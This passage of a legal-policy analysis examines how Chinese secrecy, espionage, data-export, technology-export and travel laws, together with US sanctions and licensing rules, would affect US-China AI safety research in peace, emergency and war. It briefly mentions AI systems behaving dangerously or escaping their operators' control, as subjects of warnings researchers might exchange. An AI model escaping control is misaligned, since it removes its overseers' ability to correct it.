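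One of the most important provisions for AI researchers requires institutions to protect data that becomes a state secret when they combine it (Chinese text in NPC Observer, *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart*, 2024). Maps, delivery records and photographs might each be harmless, but a training set that combined them could reveal the location of a military site.

Chinese institutions must check information for secrets before publishing it and follow special state rules before giving secrets to a foreign organization or employee. Chinese law penalizes discussing state secrets in private correspondence, sending them over an unprotected network, or taking them abroad without approval. American sanctions law, by contrast, exempts personal letters that transfer nothing of value.

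People whose jobs give them access to secrets need official approval to leave China. For a period after they quit, secrecy rules still restrict their travel and the new jobs they can take. An engineer who moves from a defense laboratory to an ordinary AI company might therefore be unable to attend a conference in Singapore, even to present unrelated work.

The revised law also mentions "work secrets", meaning non-state-secret information that an institution produces or obtains in its official work and that could do some harm if leaked. Separate rules govern how institutions must protect it. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* explains that the category applies mainly to government agencies and related bodies, and that a 2005 law already required civil servants to keep work secrets. An unpublished plan for testing government chatbots could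 be a work secret. A private company's training code probably would not be, though trade-secret law might protect it.

An official of China's secrecy administration defended the revision as a response to "new problems and challenges", according to City News Service's *Revision of Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024).

### Sentences for supplying information abroad

The two most relevant crimes are in Articles 110 and 111 of the law, as translated in China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020). Under Article 110, joining a foreign spy organization or accepting a mission from one brings ten years to life in prison, or three to ten years in minor cases. Article 111 covers anyone who steals, spies on, or illegally buys or provides state secrets or intelligence for a foreign organization or individual. It is the greater concern for a researcher because it requires no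 link to a spy agency. Both crimes can carry the death penalty if the harm is extremely serious.

China's Supreme People's Court adopted an interpretation of Article 111 in 2000. CECC's *Interpretations of Certain Issues Regarding the Specific Laws to be Used*, from a US government commission on China, reproduces the Chinese text with a partial translation. Under the interpretation, "intelligence" means information that concerns national security and interests and that is not public or should not be. Even if a document has no secrecy mark, a person is guilty if they knew or "should know" that it concerned national security and interests. The offense includes sending the information over the internet.

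The table shows how the interpretation matches sentences to what the person supplied.

| Information supplied to a foreigner | Prison term |
|---|---|
| One or two items at the "confidential" level | Up to 5 years |
| Intelligence that is not a state secret | Up to 5 years; more if it does serious harm |
| One or two items at the "secret" level, or at least three "confidential" items | 5 to 10 years |
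| One "top secret" item, or at least three "secret" items | 10 years to life; death in the worst cases |

In national security cases, Chinese criminal procedure allows the police to hold a suspect before trial for up to six months at a place they choose, outside the normal detention system. The suspect's lawyer needs police permission to visit.

Chinese criminal law can also apply to an American who never leaves Berkeley, but for serious crimes against the Chinese state, the act must also be punishable where the person committed it. Receiving an unpublished dataset is normally legal in California, so the colleague who sent it faces the greater risk.

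### Scientists and engineers who got into trouble

The case of Xue Feng, a Chinese-born American geologist, is the closest to research collaboration. He arranged for his employer, an American energy consultancy, to buy a database on the location and condition of Chinese oil wells. Chinese officers detained him in 2007, and in 2010 a Beijing court sentenced him to eight years in prison for procuring state secrets. His supporters said the government had classified the database only after the sale. China released and deported him in 2015.

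In December 2023, state security officers in Hefei detained a South Korean engineer who had worked for Samsung and then for a Chinese memory-chip maker. China's foreign ministry confirmed in October 2024 that he was under arrest on suspicion of espionage. South Korean media described him as the first South Korean held under the revised Counter-Espionage Law. His family denied that he had passed on chip technology.

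The most severe known punishment of a technology worker was for deliberate spying. In 2016 Chinese state television reported that Huang Yu, a computer technician at a cryptography institute, had been sentenced to death for selling about 150,000 documents to a foreign intelligence agency.

The best-known case in AI is an exit ban. In March 2026, while the US company Meta was trying to buy the AI company Manus, China reportedly stopped Manus's chief executive from leaving the country, according to the Japanese trade-security body CISTEC. The Chinese government blocked the deal in April.

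No AI researcher appears to have gone to prison in China for discussing ordinary research with an American, but Chinese courts often try national security cases in secret, so the public record may be incomplete. Cases outside science are also relevant to researchers. In June 2026 China detained Min Zin, an American political analyst, in Yunnan. The US government called his detention improper, while China said he was suspected of breaking its law, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

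### Sending data abroad

China's data laws separately require an organization to pass a government security assessment before it exports "important data", meaning data that could endanger national security, the economy or public health if it leaked. Letting someone abroad view data on a Chinese server counts as exporting it.

In March 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China issued rules that make ordinary academic work easier. Data from academic cooperation can be sent abroad without an assessment if it contains no personal information or important data. An organization need not treat its data as important unless the authorities have told it to or have published a notice covering that type of data. A Shanghai team could therefore send Berkeley a log of how its model answered invented questions without an assessment.

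Conversations with real users are harder to share. If a log included details of 500 people's health problems, the team would normally need either to sign a standard contract with Berkeley and file it with the authorities, or to obtain a certification. An assessment is compulsory for sending sensitive information on 10,000 or more people in a year. In serious cases, sending important data abroad without an assessment can bring a fine of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million).

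Under measures the State Council issued in 2018, if a foreign journal asks an author for government-funded data, the author must deposit the data with their own institution before sending it to the journal. This gives the institution a chance to object before anything leaves China.

### When cooperation is a technology export

Under China's technology-export regulations, which date from 2001, a Chinese researcher can export technology without selling anything. The regulations cover transfers abroad through trade, investment or "economic and technical cooperation", including licenses and technical services. If a Shanghai institute signed a contract to teach an American company its training method, that transfer would be covered. It is less clear whether the regulations apply to two professors who exchange ideas without a contract.

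The Chinese government publishes a catalogue of prohibited technologies, which nobody may export, and restricted ones, which require a license. To export a restricted technology, the exporter must obtain a letter of intent from the commerce authorities before starting substantive negotiations, then a license after signing the contract. Exporting a technology outside the catalogue needs no license, but the parties must register the contract. In 2020 the government added several AI technologies to the restricted list, including speech synthesis and systems that recommend content to individual users.

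China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers military and dual-use items, including related technical data. Like the American rule on deemed exports, it applies when a Chinese citizen or organization provides a controlled item to a foreigner. Giving controlled technical data to an American visitor at a Hangzhou laboratory could therefore count as an export.

### The October 2026 draft

On October 16, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The draft would prohibit 14 and restrict 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The prohibited technologies include core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defense, critical information infrastructure or core government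 work. Other entries cover the design of some advanced AI chips.

The controls would apply when someone deploys a model overseas and the model contains restricted technology. They would not apply to foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, app or API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). An American could therefore keep testing a Shanghai company's model online, but the company might need a license to install it on a server in California.

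The controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. The ministry also promised simpler licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that some new releases would need a license. A Chinese laboratory could freely send researchers at Berkeley a model it had posted last year, but might have to apply for a license before posting its next one.

This exemption is probably narrower than the American one. US export rules also exempt an unpublished manuscript that an author sends to a foreign co-author, if the author intends to publish it. In its explanation, the Chinese ministry mentions only technology that is already public. A Shanghai researcher who sent Berkeley an unfinished paper on a restricted training method might therefore be exporting that method.

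The consultation closed on November 15, and the list is still a draft in early December, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the ministry published it. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) cites Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics, who said the duty applies even to exports already under way. It also cites Ting Peng, a trade lawyer, who said the duty could affect investments and intellectual-property deals as well as ordinary technology transfers. If a Shanghai institute agreed to assign Berkeley a share in a patent on one of the listed technologies, the institute should check whether it has to register.

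The ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, including by AI systems that could write and modify malicious software on their own, and that most AI technologies would remain free to export. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the ministry described the revision as routine and not directed at any country. Analysts quoted by Global Times said China used to import most of its technology but now exports it too, so it needs to update the catalogue regularly.

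The government may also be considering stricter limits. Reuters reported in July that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The October draft does not restrict online access.

### The travel rules of September 2026

New rules on leaving and entering China took effect on September 15. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the Chinese text and a translation. Article 4 lets the Ministry of Commerce and other central departments stop a Chinese citizen from leaving if the person has violated rules on export control or technology trade in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Article 4 sets no maximum length for the ban.

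The same article lets the authorities bar a citizen from leaving China for six months to three years, counted from the date of return, if the person broke the law abroad and endangered national security and interests. A Chinese doctoral student who disclosed secret work at a Boston workshop might learn of the ban only when trying to fly back to the United States. The authorities must normally give written reasons for an exit ban and explain how to challenge it, but they can withhold this information if giving it could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

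Lawyers Song and Guan (2026) stressed that the rules create no general requirement to get permission before traveling. Officials may not ban someone from traveling merely for having a certain job or employer, because Article 4 requires a violation. But Song and Guan advised technology companies to consider whether a conversation or remote access to a computer could count as transferring controlled technology. They recommended keeping written records and, before staff travel, setting clear limits on what they may share.

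Travelers must give true reasons for their trip, and anyone who writes an invitation letter is responsible for its accuracy. An American host who described a technical workshop as a holiday could get the guest stopped at the airport. Foreigners who lie in a visa application can be barred from China for one to five years. Border officials must also refuse entry to foreigners on China's sanctions lists when the sanctions require it.

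The regulation's stated aims are to regulate travel, protect travelers' lawful rights and safeguard sovereignty, security and development interests, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that China's internet regulator said the measures target people involved in illegal activities, not ordinary travelers. But Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that the rules give officials a "wide remit" and that outsiders will learn how officials use it only from actual cases.

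### Reported travel approvals for AI staff

Press reports describe a stricter system than the published rules do. In May 2026 Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that government agencies had begun requiring leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad (Bloomberg Law (2026), *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*). Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Ghosh (2026), *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*).

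China had long restricted travel by university researchers, nuclear scientists and staff of state-owned companies, according to *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026). On September 28 Bloomberg reported that the authorities now also required the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives to get approval before traveling abroad. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk noted that the requirement covers even short trips, but is not a complete travel ban and may not apply to every restricted employee's family.

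The legal basis for these approvals is unclear. The September rules do not require them. The State Secrets Law requires approval for people in posts with access to secrets, but not for their families. Officials could use that law if they treated an AI company's work as secret. An employer may also have its own approval procedure. Song and Guan point out that ignoring such a procedure is normally an internal matter, and that only a formal decision by a competent authority can stop someone at the border. Even so, few employees would want to risk travelling without approval.

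If the reports are accurate, the restrictions affect meetings more than research. A DeepSeek engineer could still publish a paper and answer questions about it by e-mail, subject to the usual secrecy rules. But organizers of a private workshop in Singapore could not count on the engineer to attend, and asking for approval would alert the government to the meeting.

### Discretion instead of lists and licenses

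An American can look up whether a Chinese institute is on OFAC's list and read the general licenses that apply to it. China also publishes its technology-export catalogue, and its 2024 data rules include an exemption for academic cooperation. But researchers have no comparable list of what China treats as secrets or intelligence. That depends on whether the information affects national security or interests, which the secrecy administration may decide only after an investigation has begun.

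A violation of IEEPA is a crime only if it is willful. But Article 111 applies to an unmarked document if the person should have known that it concerned national security and interests, so a Chinese researcher who honestly misjudged a document's importance could go to prison.

A Chinese defendant cannot ask a court to strike down the statute, because Chinese courts do not have that power. China's security laws also have no equivalent of the American exemption for informational materials. Published work is still fairly safe to discuss, since "intelligence" normally means information that is not public.

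American law can be as vague as China's. The government's June 2026 letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern behind it, and TWEA's ban on messages to an enemy contains no standards for granting consent. The two countries' laws differ most in peacetime, when an American lawyer can usually tell a client whether a research e-mail is legal, while a lawyer in Shanghai may be able to say only that a prosecution is unlikely.

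### What a war would add

China can use some of its wartime powers without formally declaring war. Under the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010, the country's top legislature can order a full or partial mobilization when sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security is under threat. A fight over Taiwan would easily qualify. The government could then control telecommunications and information networks, restrict people's movements, and requisition property from companies and individuals. For example, it might take a Shanghai institute's computing cluster for the armed forces and cut the institute's internet connection to Berkeley.

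The law also lets the government require men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 to perform defense service, with some exceptions. An AI researcher with no previous military role could therefore be assigned work that made an old friendship with an American a security problem.

Article 112 of the Criminal Law makes it a crime to supply an enemy with "weapons, equipment or other military materials" in wartime. The normal sentence is ten years to life, but minor cases carry three to ten years and the gravest can carry death. A private copy of a model that identifies ships might count as military material, though the wording fits physical supplies better. A published paper on language models almost certainly would not count. Article 110 treats telling an enemy where to aim its bombs as espionage, and that charge could apply more directly to someone who gave an enemy a dataset revealing a missile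 unit's position.

The Criminal Law defines wartime only in its chapter on military offenses, where it begins when the state declares war, troops receive combat missions or an enemy attacks by surprise. A court might borrow that definition for Article 112. If so, the Chinese offense of aiding an enemy could apply from the first day of fighting, while TWEA would not apply until Congress declared war.

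Article 111 has no separate wartime penalties, but judges could more easily find in wartime that a leak had caused especially serious harm. The law does set higher wartime sentences for members of the armed forces, including those at military universities. In less serious cases, leaking military secrets normally brings up to five years in prison, but five to ten in wartime.

China appears to have no counterpart to TWEA's ban on unapproved messages to an enemy. A Shanghai researcher could probably still write to a friend in Boston about family news, if the networks were working. Privately warning an American that a Chinese model had a dangerous flaw would be much riskier. If the armed forces used that model, the flaw would be non-public information about national security, and reporting it could be a crime under Article 111 even if the researcher only wanted to prevent an accident.

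## Licenses that could keep contact lawful

A license could lift almost any American ban on contact with China, even in a declared war. But no single office could approve a whole research project. The American side might need permission from the Treasury, the Commerce Department and, in a declared war, the president, and the Chinese side might need permission from the Chinese government.

### Presidential licenses in a declared war

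Section 5(a) of TWEA lets the president license anything that section 3 forbids without a license. According to the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, the license can cover one person or a class of people, and the president can attach conditions. The president can grant or revoke a license only if doing so is compatible with the country's safety and "the successful prosecution of the war". A license to trade can go to either party, so a president could license one Beijing institute to work with Americans instead of licensing each American university.

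The president can delegate this power. Franklin Roosevelt gave the Treasury his licensing power over trade in February 1942, two months after the United States entered the war. The Act sets no deadline for a decision. No agency appears to run a licensing procedure for section 3 today, so researchers might not know where to apply in the first weeks of a war.

The president can also exempt some kinds of messages from the consent requirement in section 3(c). An exemption would suit warnings about a dangerous model, which might be useless if a censor held them for a week.

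Section 3(c) separately exempts people in the service of the US government, or of any other government except that of an enemy or an enemy's ally. But as printed in the U.S. Code, this exemption is attached to the ban on carrying letters outside the mail. The ban on messages to an enemy applies to "any person" and does not repeat the exemption. Prosecutors would be very unlikely to charge a diplomat for delivering an official note, but a scientist at a federal laboratory would be safer with written consent. A professor whose only tie to the government is a federal grant is probably not in government service.

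### Applying to OFAC

Under IEEPA, a researcher whose work fits no general license must ask OFAC for a specific one. Under OFAC's procedure, as FindLaw reproduced it in January 2025, anyone with an interest in the transaction can apply online but must name everyone involved. OFAC can ask for more information and require reports as a condition of the license. A denied applicant may ask OFAC to reconsider if the facts change.

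OFAC generally releases license applications and licenses requested under the Freedom of Information Act, unless an exemption applies. A Chinese researcher might therefore hesitate to let an American university name her in its application.

The procedure sets no deadline. *Applying for OFAC Licenses*, a guide from the law firm OFAC Lawyer, estimates four to six months for simple requests and up to a year or longer for complex ones. Export Compliance Daily's *Iranian Americans Facing OFAC Licensing Delays for Iran Property Sales* (2024) quotes a law firm that knew of applicants who had waited more than two years. A case note, *OFAC Case No SDGT 1471 1*, describes an application that OFAC returned after about two and a half years because the State Department had given OFAC no policy guidance. A request to work with a blocked Chinese AI institute would also raise foreign-policy questions, so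 it could stall in the same way.

A policy change can also make a license application almost hopeless. On September 10, 2026, OFAC's *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations* (2026) announced a "presumption of denial" for Iran-related applications. The exceptions are licenses that the law requires and certain cases, such as those involving a risk to "life, limb, or environmental safety". If OFAC adopted the same policy for China, it would probably refuse to license a joint paper but might license a warning that a model was helping people make a pathogen.

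### Applying to Commerce

An OFAC license does not replace an export license. If a project involves closed weights, private code or other technology that requires a license under the EAR, the American side must also apply to the Commerce Department. The application describes the item, the recipient and the intended use, and the Defense, State and Energy departments can review it.

Commerce's rules give the government 90 days from registering a license application to decide it or refer it to the president. Some delays do not count toward the 90 days, such as time spent waiting for the applicant's answers. A team that commits to publishing its results and code can usually avoid applying, because the EAR does not cover open research.

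### Permission from Beijing

If the Chinese government has forbidden compliance with a US sanction, a Chinese citizen or organization can ask the Ministry of Commerce for an exemption. The ministry must decide within 30 days of accepting the application, or promptly in urgent cases, according to Squire Patton Boggs. Researchers who want to keep working together might need such an exemption. For example, OFAC could license a project on condition that the partner in Beijing excludes a blocked institute's staff, and the partner might need an exemption before it could accept that condition.

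For a technology on China's restricted list, the authorities have 30 working days to decide on the required letter of intent and another 15 to decide on the license. That adds up to nine weeks, not counting the negotiations in between. For dual-use items under the Export Control Law, the limit is 45 working days.

China reportedly requires leading AI staff to get approval to travel. It has published no procedure or timetable for these approvals. Video calls would avoid the need for them. But neither a technology-export license nor a travel approval would protect a researcher who disclosed a state secret.

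### Academic licenses for Iran and Cuba

OFAC's *General License G* (2014) allowed American universities to sign student exchange agreements with Iranian ones, give scholarships to their students and offer some online courses. It also let American students do noncommercial research at Iranian universities, but limited graduate-level research to the humanities, social sciences, law and business. Even when it was in force, it would not have let an American doctoral student do machine-learning research in Tehran. The license also excluded software and technology, as well as services to anyone blocked under another sanctions program.

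OFAC suspended the license indefinitely on August 24, 2026. By then the United States had been fighting Iran for almost six months, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2026). OFAC's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2026) also suspended the license for conferences in the United States and third countries, so an embargo on China copied from the current Iran rules would not include a conference license. OFAC cited Iran's attacks on American allies, its weapons programs and its disruption of energy markets, but no misconduct by students or professors.

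OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026) gave universities until September 8 to wind down their exchanges. OFAC did not suspend the publishing license. Steptoe's *Treasury Launches New Broad Iran Sanctions Initiative and Expands Secondary Sanctions Risk* (2026) warns that OFAC can narrow or revoke any general license with little notice.

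The Cuba rules restrict research less, although they are based on section 5(b) of TWEA. The White House's *Continuation of the Exercise of Certain Authorities* (2026) extended that authority to September 2027. eCFR's *Educational activities* lets Americans set up "joint non-commercial academic research projects" with Cuban universities on any subject. Software and technology may need a separate Commerce license.

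OFAC has also narrowed its licenses for Cuba. On September 30, 2026, it ended the license for attending or organizing professional meetings there, and Americans already in Cuba for such meetings had until October 30 to leave, according to OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Universities may still sponsor noncommercial academic seminars related to Cuba.

The best model for a license covering AI safety research may be a Cuba license for medical research. It covers "all transactions incident to joint medical research projects with Cuban nationals" (CustomsMobile, *Certain transactions related to medical research and Cuban-origin pharmaceuticals; research samples*), but not travel. OFAC (2016) extended it to commercial projects. Because it licenses a whole subject, researchers do not have to match every payment or task to a list. But medical research is easier to define than AI safety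 research, which can also make models more capable.

### The humanitarian licenses of 2022

In December 2022, after the United Nations Security Council created a humanitarian exception to its asset freezes, OFAC added a set of general licenses to many of its sanctions programs. One covers nongovernmental organizations' noncommercial work that directly benefits civilians, including disaster relief, health projects, education, environmental protection and conflict prevention. The license generally forbids payments to a blocked person, except for such things as taxes, permits and public utilities.

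Under a similar license for China, an American nonprofit could argue that unofficial talks on keeping AI out of nuclear command systems count as conflict prevention. A study of whether chatbots deceive their users would be harder to fit into any of the license's categories.

Another of the 2022 licenses covers the US government's official business, including work by its contractors and grantees. If a federal agency hired a university to exchange warnings with Chinese laboratories, the university might not need a specific license. But its Chinese contacts could be charged with espionage for giving information to a US government project.

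### A joint project in three situations

Suppose an American university team and a Beijing institute test openly available models for dangerous behavior. They hold monthly calls, share test code and are writing a paper together. They will publish everything. A private American foundation has given the university $200,000 to pass on to the institute, and the project uses no federal money.

The table shows the position under American law if no license applies. In the middle column, the institute is an SDN.

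| Activity | Peace, with the institute on no list | Declared emergency, with the institute blocked | Declared war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly calls | Lawful if nobody shares controlled technology | Personal talk lawful; planning tests together forbidden. **Uncertain:** discussing published results | Forbidden without consent. **Slightly uncertain:** whether the ban on messages covers a live call |
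| Shared test code | Lawful | Writing or fixing code for the institute forbidden. **Uncertain:** sending code that is already public | Private transfers forbidden. **Uncertain:** posting the code for everyone |
| Joint paper | Lawful | Forbidden, in OFAC's view. **Uncertain:** whether a court would agree | Forbidden, because the team would be carrying out an agreement with an enemy |
| $200,000 grant | Lawful | Forbidden | Forbidden |

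Chinese law could affect the project even in peacetime. The institute would have to check its methods against China's technology-export catalogue. If the foundation paid the institute directly, a 2017 Chinese law on foreign nongovernmental organizations would require the foundation to register an office in China or have a Chinese partner file the activity with the police. Cooperation between universities and research institutes falls under separate rules.

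If OFAC blocked the institute, the team could ask for one specific license covering all four activities. Until OFAC answered, the team would have to stop everything but personal conversation and perhaps some discussion of published work. The team could miss a year of monthly calls, by the law firm's estimate. The grant would be the hardest part to license, because it could free the institute's own funds for other work. Even with a license, a bank might refuse the transfer. The team would probably have a better chance if it dropped the grant and asked only for the calls, code and paper.

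A listing on the Entity List alone would restrict contact far less. All four activities could continue without a license because the work is open and no federal money is involved.

In a declared war, a license under section 5(a) could cover the agreement, the code and the money, and could also serve as consent for the calls. If the institute was still blocked under IEEPA, the team would need OFAC's permission too. When a new IEEPA program for Cuba joined the older one under TWEA in May 2026, OFAC solved a similar problem with *General License No. 1* (2026), which allowed under the new program most of what the old one already permitted. A wartime license could likewise carry existing IEEPA permissions over to TWEA.

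### What an AI safety license might cover

OFAC has no general license for AI safety. One might allow Americans to do the following without applying:

1. Exchange warnings with anyone in China that an AI system has behaved dangerously, escaped its operators' control or helped someone to plan serious harm, and answer questions about what happened.
2. Exchange and explain published methods for testing AI systems, and the published results.
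3. Write papers about such tests with researchers at civilian institutions, and write the test code, if the authors will make both public.
4. Hold calls and meetings for these purposes, including meetings in other countries.

The license would exclude unpublished model weights, training code, chips, computing accounts and help making a model more capable. It would also exclude payments to a blocked person and joint work with armed forces, intelligence agencies or weapons laboratories, although Americans could still warn them of a danger. Anything that needed a Commerce license would still need one.

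For the university and the Beijing institute, this license would keep the calls, the code and the paper lawful, but not the grant. Allowing the code matters because the eCFR text of the Iran publishing license excludes services for developing software. Warnings would not have to be public.

The hardest thing to distinguish would be warning a laboratory about a problem with its model from helping to fix it. An American who gave the warning and then rewrote the training procedure would need a specific license for the rewriting, because it would help improve the product.

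### Leakage, spying and politics

A test for dangerous behavior can also help a laboratory build a better model. If a test shows that a model loses track of its instructions after an hour's work, engineers learn what to fix. Limiting the second permission to published methods would address much of this concern, because Chinese laboratories can already read those methods. Researchers would learn more from writing code together than from reading the finished paper, so a cautious government might drop the third permission and keep the rest.

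Both governments could use the calls to collect intelligence. Chinese officials might tell participants to ask about models that American companies have not released, and American agencies might question the professors afterwards. A license could forbid discussion of unreleased models and laboratory security, and require universities to record who took part. But if an American had to report every call to the US government, a Chinese colleague might look like an informant. Keeping the records at the university would be safer, though the president could still demand them under IEEPA.

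A president would also have to defend the license while American forces were fighting China. The Iran suspensions show how easily academic contact can become part of a pressure campaign. OFAC ended the exchange and conference licenses but left publishing alone, and its new policy on applications makes an exception for risks to life, which suggests that permissions for publishing and for protecting life would last. The government could therefore license warnings separately from meetings, so that it could suspend the meetings without stopping the warnings.

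Finally, an American license would not bind the Chinese government. The institute might still need a Chinese technology-export license, and its staff might need approval to attend a meeting in Singapore. China has published no comparable general license for AI safety work. Ideally the two governments would name the same institutions and allow the same activities, but negotiating this might be impossible during a war.

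Joint research could not continue without China's permission, but a warning from an American could still be useful, because a researcher in Beijing can read it and act on it without sending anything abroad.
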